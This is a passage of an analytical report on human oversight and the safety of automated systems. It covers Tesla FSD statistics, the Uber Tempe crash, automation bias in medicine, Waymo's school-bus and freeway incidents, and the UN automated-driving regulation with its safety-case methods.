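Even that comparison doesn't account for where people drive. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that about 42 percent of FSD miles in the company's October report were off the highway. Suppose every car, with or without FSD, crashes once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere. If manual drivers drove 70 percent of their miles off the highway, they would average 1.29 million miles per crash. FSD would average 1.77 million, 37 percent more, without preventing any crashes. A difference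 this large in where people drive would explain some of the threefold advantage but not most of it. Drivers may also avoid using FSD in bad weather or confusing traffic, which would inflate the advantage further.

Tesla's crash data is also incomplete. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA found severe crashes that Tesla didn't know about, since a car can't send crash data without a mobile signal or with a broken antenna. Even with a working connection, Tesla mostly received data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18 percent of crashes reported to the police.

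If the threefold advantage is real, it is a good argument for letting people use FSD. But it measures the car and the driver together, not how many of the car's mistakes drivers catch. A car that rarely made dangerous mistakes could reach the same figure with an inattentive driver.

### Uber's test driver in Tempe

Tesla relies on its customers to supervise Autopilot, but paying someone to supervise doesn't ensure they pay attention either. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's 2019 report. The operator, who was paid to monitor the car, was looking at her phone.

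Uber had made her job harder in several ways. It had recently reduced the crew from two people to one, disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving, and programmed that system to wait one second before responding to an emergency. Managers could review video of their operators but rarely did. Uber also had no safety management system, and having one might have led someone to examine the combined effect of these decisions. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

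### Two tests in medicine

Doctors have more training than drivers and usually more time, so they are a good test of whether the problem is limited to cars. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram, correctly for the first 10 and wrongly for 12 of the remaining 40.

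| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows a safeguard to fail on no more than 10 percent of demands. The comparison is rough because not every wrong rating would harm a patient, and people may behave differently in an experiment. But the radiologists had time, the full image and the authority to disagree. Seeing the suggestion seems to have influenced their judgement, so their errors depended on the machine's, as in a common-cause failure. Asking radiologists to record their own rating before they see the suggestion would remove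 some of that dependence.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The 95 percent confidence interval for the six-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

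All 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the drop more worrying. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the drop. If the effect is real, routine use of AI weakens the skills of the people who are supposed to take over when it fails.

### When a supervisor reduces the risk

A supervisor who is badly placed to catch a system's errors can still be useful to the company that appoints her. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that a clinician who makes the final decision on an AI's recommendation may be held legally liable for the system's faults. *Benavides* shows that courts don't always allow this, but the verdict came six years after the crash. A company that expects its supervisors to take the blame also has less reason to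 find out whether they can do the job.

Human oversight works best when the system can't act until a person decides, and that person can check its output against independent evidence. A pharmacist who checks each answer against the patient's record before it goes out meets both conditions, provided the clinic gives her enough time. A driver using Autopilot has to notice an error while the car is moving, often with no warning that anything is wrong. Treating a missed error as driver misuse settles who is liable but doesn't make the next driver more attentive.

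The clinic could test which kind of oversight it has by slipping known dangerous answers into the pharmacist's queue and removing any she approves before they reach a patient. If she catches 95 of 100, she cuts the risk from the answers she reviews by a factor of about 20. If she catches 30, she cuts it by less than a third, and the clinic mostly relies on her to take the blame. A carmaker can't plant hazards on a public road, but it can test ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a closed track after an hour of uneventful automated driving, then restrict the system to the roads and speeds at which enough of them reacted in time.

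## Waymo's robotaxis and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its system is at Level 4 on the SAE scale, so within its operational design domain it does all the driving and must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails. When the system can't interpret a situation, it can send a query to a *remote assistant*, a person who gives information or advice but doesn't steer.

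### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
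| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row works out to three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it. Among injury crashes, the gap is widest for single-vehicle crashes (2, against an expected 72) and crashes at junctions (15 against 404), and narrowest for rear-end collisions (88 against 169).

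Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports that operators must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and traffic data from the same counties, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to compensate. Without that correction, the comparison would still show about 74 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

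Three serious crashes is a small count, but the difference from the human rate is too large to be luck. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction in serious crashes between 85 and 99 percent if the human rate is right. The interval doesn't account for differences between Waymo's driving and the human driving it is compared with. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, its five areas get little snow, and the comparison covers only ordinary streets because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include them. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A closer match removed much of Tesla's advantage, but it removes less of Waymo's. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which Waymo says is still under peer review, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for all drivers and 90 percent fewer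 than for drivers of recent models.

Waymo does the main analysis itself, but the crash reports are public, anyone can download the data behind the figures, and the method has been peer reviewed. Outside analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Understanding AI examined 45 of the most serious recent crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off.

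### Enough miles for injuries, too few for deaths

By the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that Waymo's rate was below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. If there were three such crashes, showing this would take about 37 million miles, and Waymo has driven seven times that distance.

Deaths are much rarer. Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US rate. Waymo would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does better, or about 470 million with one. To show that it is ten times better, it would need three billion miles without a fatal crash. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March. At the pace of spring 2026, reaching three billion would take more than 13 years, during which Waymo would replace its software many times. Waymo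 says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. The fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is indirect evidence.

### Atlanta and Austin

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign from its left side. Every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, because a child may run across the road from behind the bus.

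On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down its other side past the extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a local television station broadcast a video of the incident. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very probably happened already.

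After seeing news that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses in Atlanta, the Austin Independent School District in Texas reviewed footage from its own buses' stop-sign cameras. None of its drivers had reported a problem, but the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just walked in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's schools, which had to rely on people noticing violations, had counted six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

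On 20 November, the district wrote to Waymo reporting about 1.5 violations a week (Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025)). It asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, when children were travelling (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo had not stopped. The district's police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating" (quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (2025)).

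### A rule about getting out of the way

Waymo explained the cause in its recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 the company changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the road.

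Both rules are sensible, but the software had no firm order of priority between them. A hazard analysis is supposed to find this sort of conflict before release. The earlier software also had the rule against obstructing buses and didn't behave this way, so testing the new prediction method by itself might well have missed the problem.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on the 17th. On 2 December its safety board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. In announcing the recall, Waymo said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

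According to the recall notice, only 12 citations were tied to this fault, and the first known event was on 22 September. The Atlanta schools' count of violations goes back to May, so the August software can't explain all of them. Fixing it might leave other causes in place.

Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December. On 19 December a Waymo car moved through an oncoming lane while a child was about to cross to a waiting bus (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January (School Transportation News). The NTSB opened its own investigation that month and later added another incident, from 25 March (Talk1370).

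### The remote assistant's answer

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. Just before eight in the morning, an empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus that had stopped on a wide street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop signs out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

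Then it sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four cars with human drivers passed the bus. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the signs were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The software had put the car in the safest available state, but a wrong answer from a human assistant took it out of that state. The recall may have fixed the fault in the rule about obstructing buses, but this violation created the same hazard through a different failure. A search for every way a car could pass a loading bus would have needed to include errors by the assistant.

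The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant said no. Of the five things a human supervisor needs, the assistant clearly had authority, since one word was enough to move the car. The right fix will depend largely on whether the video showed the lights clearly and how long the assistant had to look at it. If the lights were hard to see, a more careful employee wouldn't help much, and a second assistant looking at the same video might make the same mistake.

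A more cautious design would let a "no" release the car only if its own cameras no longer detected the lights or the sign. That would make sense because a car that waits unnecessarily behind a bus holds up traffic for a minute or two, whereas one that leaves too early may hit a child. The rule would occasionally leave a car stuck for no reason, and someone would have to set a limit on how often that could happen.

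Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but that finding doesn't show how often the assistants give wrong answers. Waymo could measure this by mixing recorded bus encounters, for which the right answers are known, into the assistants' live questions, much as the clinic could test its pharmacist with planted errors.

### What the crash rate could not detect

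The faulty software went out widely in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it on 5 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time. If nobody had been seriously hurt, this was just enough to show that the faulty version caused fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Nearly all the miles in Waymo's record came from earlier versions. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new that autumn, safe miles with older software had not predicted it.

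More miles wouldn't have helped much, because the crash rate measures harm, and driving past loading school buses was a hazard that had not yet caused any. Waymo points out that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus, so the risk was certainly lower than with an inattentive human driver. But the absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. By January there were 33 recorded violations, 24 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, so the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1 in 11 such passes hits a child.

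Detection doesn't always prevent a collision either. On 23 January a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road between parked or queuing vehicles near her school. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14.

### Is a Waymo better than a human near a school bus?

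Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident of doing better than human drivers around school buses. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he cited thousands of safe encounters a week and noted that Austin had once recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Bus officials estimate 42 million a year nationally. On 12 January, for example, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

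Total violations can't show whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, because there are far more human drivers. At 1.5 violations a week over a school year of about 36 weeks, Waymo would have had 54, or about half a percent of 10,000. Its cars were therefore as good as the average driver only if they made up at least half a percent of the traffic meeting school buses. Koopman made what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a school bus, for Waymo and for everyone else, and neither side's statement includes it.

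A violation rate would also miss repeat offending. Koopman notes that only about 2 percent of Austin drivers who are caught offend again, while Waymo's cars, which all run the same software, kept doing so for months. He thinks a human driver with dozens of these violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison isn't entirely fair to a fleet that drives as much as hundreds of people, but because the cars share software, one bad release can put the same fault in 3,000 of them at once, and a later release can remove it from all of them.

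### What it would take to show that a fix works

The recall notice mentions "successful validation" of the fix before installation but doesn't describe the tests. Collecting evidence on public roads would have taken longer than Waymo allowed. At 1.5 violations a week, it takes two school weeks without a violation to show that the rate has fallen at all, and twenty to show that it has fallen to a tenth of that level. Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November, and the next citation came within about two weeks.

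Waymo could have tested the new software more quickly and safely by replaying its recorded encounters, driving past a real bus on a closed track, or putting safety drivers in its Austin cars during school hours. The company did meet with the school district, and together they collected data on different light patterns. This was useful, but Waymo should have done it before claiming that the problem was solved.

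In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. But in Austin's count, 19 of the first 24 violations happened before then, so the agency must either have reports from elsewhere or be leaving out some of Austin's early violations.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). This is better evidence than it had offered before. The period covers roughly 20 school weeks, allowing for the summer holiday. If the bus cameras in Austin caught every violation and Waymo's cars kept meeting buses as often, the violation rate there would now be below about one every seven weeks, compared with 1.5 a week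 a year earlier. In cities without cameras on their buses, though, a lack of citations may only mean that violations went unrecorded.

### Suspending service at school times

Waymo could have narrowed its operational design domain in November 2025 by keeping its cars off Austin's streets during the school district's hours. Eliminating a hazard ranks first in the hierarchy of controls, and it works even when nobody understands the cause. It still carries some risk, because passengers may travel with a human driver instead.

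Suppose Waymo drove 100,000 miles a week in Austin during those hours (an invented figure). By its own data for the city, replacing those miles with average human driving would add an injury crash about every four weeks and a serious-injury crash about every 59 weeks. At the old rate, its cars would pass about 88 loading buses in 59 weeks of school traffic. Suspension would reduce serious injuries only if more than about 1 in 88 of those passes seriously injured someone. We can't tell from the 33 recorded passes whether the true rate is above or below that.

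This is a stronger case for carrying on than any Waymo made in public, but it has a weakness besides the invented mileage. The passengers chose to travel by road, while the children at the bus stop had no say and would bear the whole risk of the fault. Waymo also had options between full service and none. Koopman suggests using safety drivers, or using the online apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them. Either would have kept much of the benefit to passengers. He also asks what conditions should make a company suspend service, and whether people outside the company should help set them. Like an error budget, these conditions have to be set before a fault appears.

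### Freeway construction zones

Waymo did narrow its operating domain a few months later over another hazard. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in nine days. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had put some operational measures in place. On 18 May seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and deal with the causes. It recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

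Nobody was hurt in the Austin school bus incidents either, so the severity of the outcome can't explain the different response. Waymo may have responded differently because avoiding school buses would have meant losing more business. A company can remove freeways from its map and still serve most of a city, but school buses use ordinary streets at the hours when many people want a taxi. The citations and hearings over Austin may also have made Waymo more cautious by then.

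Waymo's freeway fix also failed. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless services in the state, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

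Restricting the domain could only keep cars out of freeway construction zones while they were off the freeway. The weak point was the decision to return to the freeway. Five months after a remote assistant's mistake had sent a car past a school bus, one of the June measures gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that had already entered a construction zone.

The ban is to last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV has publicly named the situations but not an acceptable failure rate. To be 95 percent confident that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed zones it meets, the DMV could ask for 3,000 varied encounters with no incursions. Waymo is still testing on freeways outside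 California with trained specialists at the wheel, so it could collect these encounters without carrying passengers, provided the specialists stay alert and Waymo counts every time they have to take over.

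## The UN regulation on automated driving

The first worldwide rules for automated driving set no acceptable failure rate, and neither do California's conditions for lifting Waymo's freeway ban. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the worldwide rules on 24 June 2026. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They apply to systems that do all the driving while switched on, so they cover robotaxis like Waymo's but not Tesla's supervised systems.

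### Where the rules bind, and from when

Countries control the safety of new cars in one of two ways. EU states use *type approval*, in which a government authority tests and approves a vehicle before anyone may sell it. The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the rules. The forum adopted a separate text for each system, under two different treaties.

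UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval. Once it takes effect, a country that applies it will generally accept approvals from the others. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to take effect within about a month. It fails if more than a fifth of the members object. A country can accept the regulation but delay applying it.

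Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is the parallel text, under a treaty that includes the United States. It doesn't bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Members are supposed to start that process, and to explain in writing if they decide they can't finish it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and this one sets no numerical limits on performance. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks the forum's working papers.

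China has gone further with a mandatory standard for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs reports applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate had told a forum working group that the national rules built on the global draft and added more detailed provisions, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Even where Regulation 185 applies, it covers only the vehicle. National and local governments still decide whether a company may run a driverless taxi service.

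### What a manufacturer has to do

Sidley describes the duties in the draft that a forum working group approved in January 2026. Later amendments were mostly editorial but also changed some provisions on fallbacks and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

The manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with regular independent audits, both internal and external. Uber had no such system when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain in detail, including roads, speeds, weather, lighting and other traffic.

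The manufacturer then has to test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads. A simulator can run a million encounters, but its fog or its pedestrians may be unrealistic. Track tests use a real car but cover only a few staged situations, and public roads are fully realistic but seldom produce dangerous situations. The manufacturer must therefore show how far its simulator can be trusted. If the simulated car stops in 50 metres but the real one takes 56 in the same manoeuvre on a track, any simulated near miss with less than 6 metres to spare might have been a collision in reality.

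The approval authority can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises proposals for the official guidance that would let the authority's assessors choose test scenarios inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it. The manufacturer would have to find the root cause of any collision during testing. If the system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

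After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder, like an aircraft's. CLEPA, which represents Europe's automotive suppliers, objects in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that keeping too much data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. Suppliers would bear some of those costs, but someone does have to decide which events are worth keeping.

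Near misses are the obvious candidates. The European Commission tested several warning signs on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, with an AUC of 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Tracking this distance could show, before anyone gets hurt, that a new software release follows other cars too closely. But crashes are so rare that most alarms would still come from ordinary driving, and following distance would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were passing school buses.

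### A safety case for fog

The regulation centres on the safety case, in which the manufacturer argues that its system creates no unreasonable risk. In an example with invented figures, a company wants to run a driverless shuttle at 50 miles per hour on a country road, and the shuttle's operating domain requires visibility of at least 100 metres. The safety case would address the hazard that fog hides a stopped vehicle until the shuttle is too close to brake in time.

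The overall *claim* is that fog doesn't create an unreasonable risk of hitting a stopped vehicle. The *argument* is that visibility is always either above or below 100 metres. If it is above, the shuttle detects the vehicle in time and brakes, and if it is below, the shuttle detects the fog and stops somewhere safe. This gives three smaller claims, each of which needs *evidence*.

| Claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
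|---|---|---|
| With 100 metres of visibility, the shuttle sees a stopped vehicle and brakes in time | In 300 track runs in artificial fog, it always saw the vehicle at 80 metres or more | Real fog may affect the sensors differently |
| The shuttle notices when visibility falls below 100 metres | It noticed in all 300 recorded drives into real fog | The recordings come from 12 foggy mornings on one road |
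| Once it notices, it stops in a safe place | It did so in 10,000 simulated stops and 50 on a track | Parts of the real road have no safe place to stop |

The braking claim has some margin. At 50 miles per hour, the shuttle covers about 22.4 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it travels 11 metres before braking and 50 while braking, or 61 metres in total.

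The weakest claim is that the shuttle notices fog. The 300 drives without a miss amount to only about 12 independent trials, because drives on the same morning go through much the same fog. By the rule of three, 12 independent trials without a miss show a miss rate below roughly 1 in 4, while 300 would show a rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle also judges visibility with the cameras it uses to look for obstacles, so low fog that hides a stopped car but leaves the treetops clear could make it miss both the car and the fog. This is a realistic worry, since Tesla's software failed to detect poor visibility, or warned too late, in the crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

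Running another 10,000 simulated stops would not strengthen the safety case. The company would do better to record fog on other roads and in other seasons. It could also install a visibility sensor beside the road and suspend the service whenever the reading fell below 200 metres. The shuttle's own fog detection would then be a backup.

A shuttle that stops in a foggy lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal on the guidance, says that a vehicle that leaves its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. If a stretch of road has no safe place to stop, the company may have to remove that stretch from the operating domain.

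The roadside sensor would also let the company test its safety case in service by comparing the sensor's reading with the shuttle's own estimate on every foggy day. If the shuttle missed the fog twice in the first ten days, the company would have to rewrite the case. Ideally, it would already have agreed with the regulator to suspend the service while it did so.

### Four standards for different kinds of danger

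The UN rules require a safety case but don't include a method for finding hazards such as fog. Engineers use industry standards for that, including four that cover different questions.

- **ISO 26262** asks what happens when something breaks. It deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead camera or a corrupted memory chip. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A driverless car loses most of the benefit of that last factor.
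- **ISO 21448** asks what happens when everything works and the car is still unsafe. In fog, a healthy camera can miss a stopped lorry because the camera was never good enough for those conditions. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver picking up a phone.
- **UL 4600** asks whether the safety case is complete. It lists topics that the case must address and mistakes to look for, but sets no pass mark for how safe the product must be.
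- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, asks how to show that an AI component is safe enough for its role in a vehicle. It covers the training data, the testing of the trained model and its monitoring in use.

All four standards apply to the fog example. ISO 26262 covers a cracked lens, and ISO 21448 covers an undamaged lens that can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800 would lead engineers to ask whether 12 mornings were enough to train and test the fog detector, and UL 4600 would help a reviewer notice if nobody had considered the traffic behind the vehicle.

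Newer *end-to-end* systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, make all this harder. Older self-driving software has separate parts for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a route, so engineers can make a claim about each part. In an end-to-end system, the shuttle's fog detector might not exist as a separate part to test. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has warned the forum that such systems give little insight into their decisions, that failures may be hard to reproduce, and that accident investigators may struggle to find the root cause. Japan wants the forum to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements.

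The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly so that manufacturers don't need a new approval every time they update a model. This would save a lot of work, but an audit can't replace test results, which are only valid for the version tested. At a minimum, the manufacturer should have to rerun its most important tests after each update and report any results that get worse.

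### The competent and careful driver

An automated system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their messages. If such people drove 5 percent of all miles and caused 40 percent of serious crashes, everyone else would drive 95 percent of the miles and cause 60 percent of the crashes, so their crash rate would be about 63 percent of the average. A system that was 25 percent safer than average would have a crash rate of 75 percent of the average, which is still worse than theirs.

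The regulation doesn't define the competent and careful driver in numbers. Under the proposed guidance wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may use data on real drivers, a *reference driver* (a model of how a good driver would respond) or a list of good drivers' behaviours. The wording doesn't presume that one approach is better than another.

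The choice of reference driver can change the result of a test. Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops after about 23 metres and misses the child. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds hits the child at about 24 miles per hour. Both reaction times are plausible for an alert person, so a manufacturer that picked the slower driver could claim a pass for a car that hit the child at 20 miles per hour.

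Both models also leave out a driver's anticipation of hazards. A careful driver who saw a school or a row of parked cars would probably have slowed down before the child appeared. Waymo's estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at 14 miles per hour can be questioned on the same grounds. Lists of behaviours can include this kind of anticipation, but only if somebody thinks to add it.

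### Three other definitions of "safe enough"

The simplest alternative is to require automated vehicles to crash less often than the average driver. Anyone with good crash data can check this, and no manufacturer can redefine it. But good performance in some situations can hide bad performance in others. Waymo's cars, for example, easily pass this test on injuries but have still driven past stopped school buses.

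Families for Safe Streets, a US organisation of crash victims and their relatives, has proposed a rule to fix this, which its policy counsel, Marco Conner, describes in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. Automated vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across their operating domains, and at least as safe as human drivers in each one. The group also wants regulators to be able to suspend a company for repeated violations, such as passing school buses, even if nobody has been hurt.

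The condition on single domains is the more useful half, but its usefulness depends on how finely regulators divide the domains. If "city streets" is one domain, performance around school buses is again averaged with everything else. If regulators use 20 smaller domains, a company needs enough miles in each. For serious injuries on Waymo's streets, enough meant about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash. At that rate, 20 domains would take 280 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's whole record. Regulators would also need to know how often humans crash in each domain, and nobody has good figures for some domains, such as streets with a loading school bus.

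The tenfold average is a demanding target too. By Waymo's figures, its cars meet it for crashes that cause serious injuries but not for injury crashes in general. They have five to six times fewer of those than human drivers. It seems hard to justify banning a car that is five times safer than the people who would otherwise be driving.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, made a general version of that argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures and compared releasing automated cars when they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, partly because the cars began saving lives sooner and because Kalra and Groves expected them to improve through use.

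A rough calculation shows that the case for early release depends heavily on whether it speeds up improvement or slows it down. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose automated cars took over a tenth of the driving, which would otherwise cause 4,000 deaths. Cars that were 10 percent safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that were ten times safer would save 3,600. If the better cars arrive in five years whatever happens, releasing the slightly safer ones now saves 2,000 lives. If early release brings the better cars forward by a year, it saves another 3,200. But if early crashes cause a public backlash that delays the better cars by a year, early release saves 2,400 lives over six years, while waiting saves 3,600.

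It also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10 percent safer. If human drivers would have N fatal crashes over a given distance, the count varies by chance by about √N. N must be about 270 before a 10 percent reduction can be distinguished from chance. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, that means 27 billion miles, about a hundred times Waymo's record. A regulator who approved a car believed to be 10 percent safer might be approving one that was 10 percent more dangerous. RAND's argument is much stronger for a car with a large, measured reduction in injuries than for one whose maker expects a small reduction in deaths.

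### Do manufacturers write their own exam?

One of the chairs of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer can therefore choose its own reference driver, write its own safety case and select most of the evidence. Critics of process-based rules say this lets manufacturers set the standard they are judged by.

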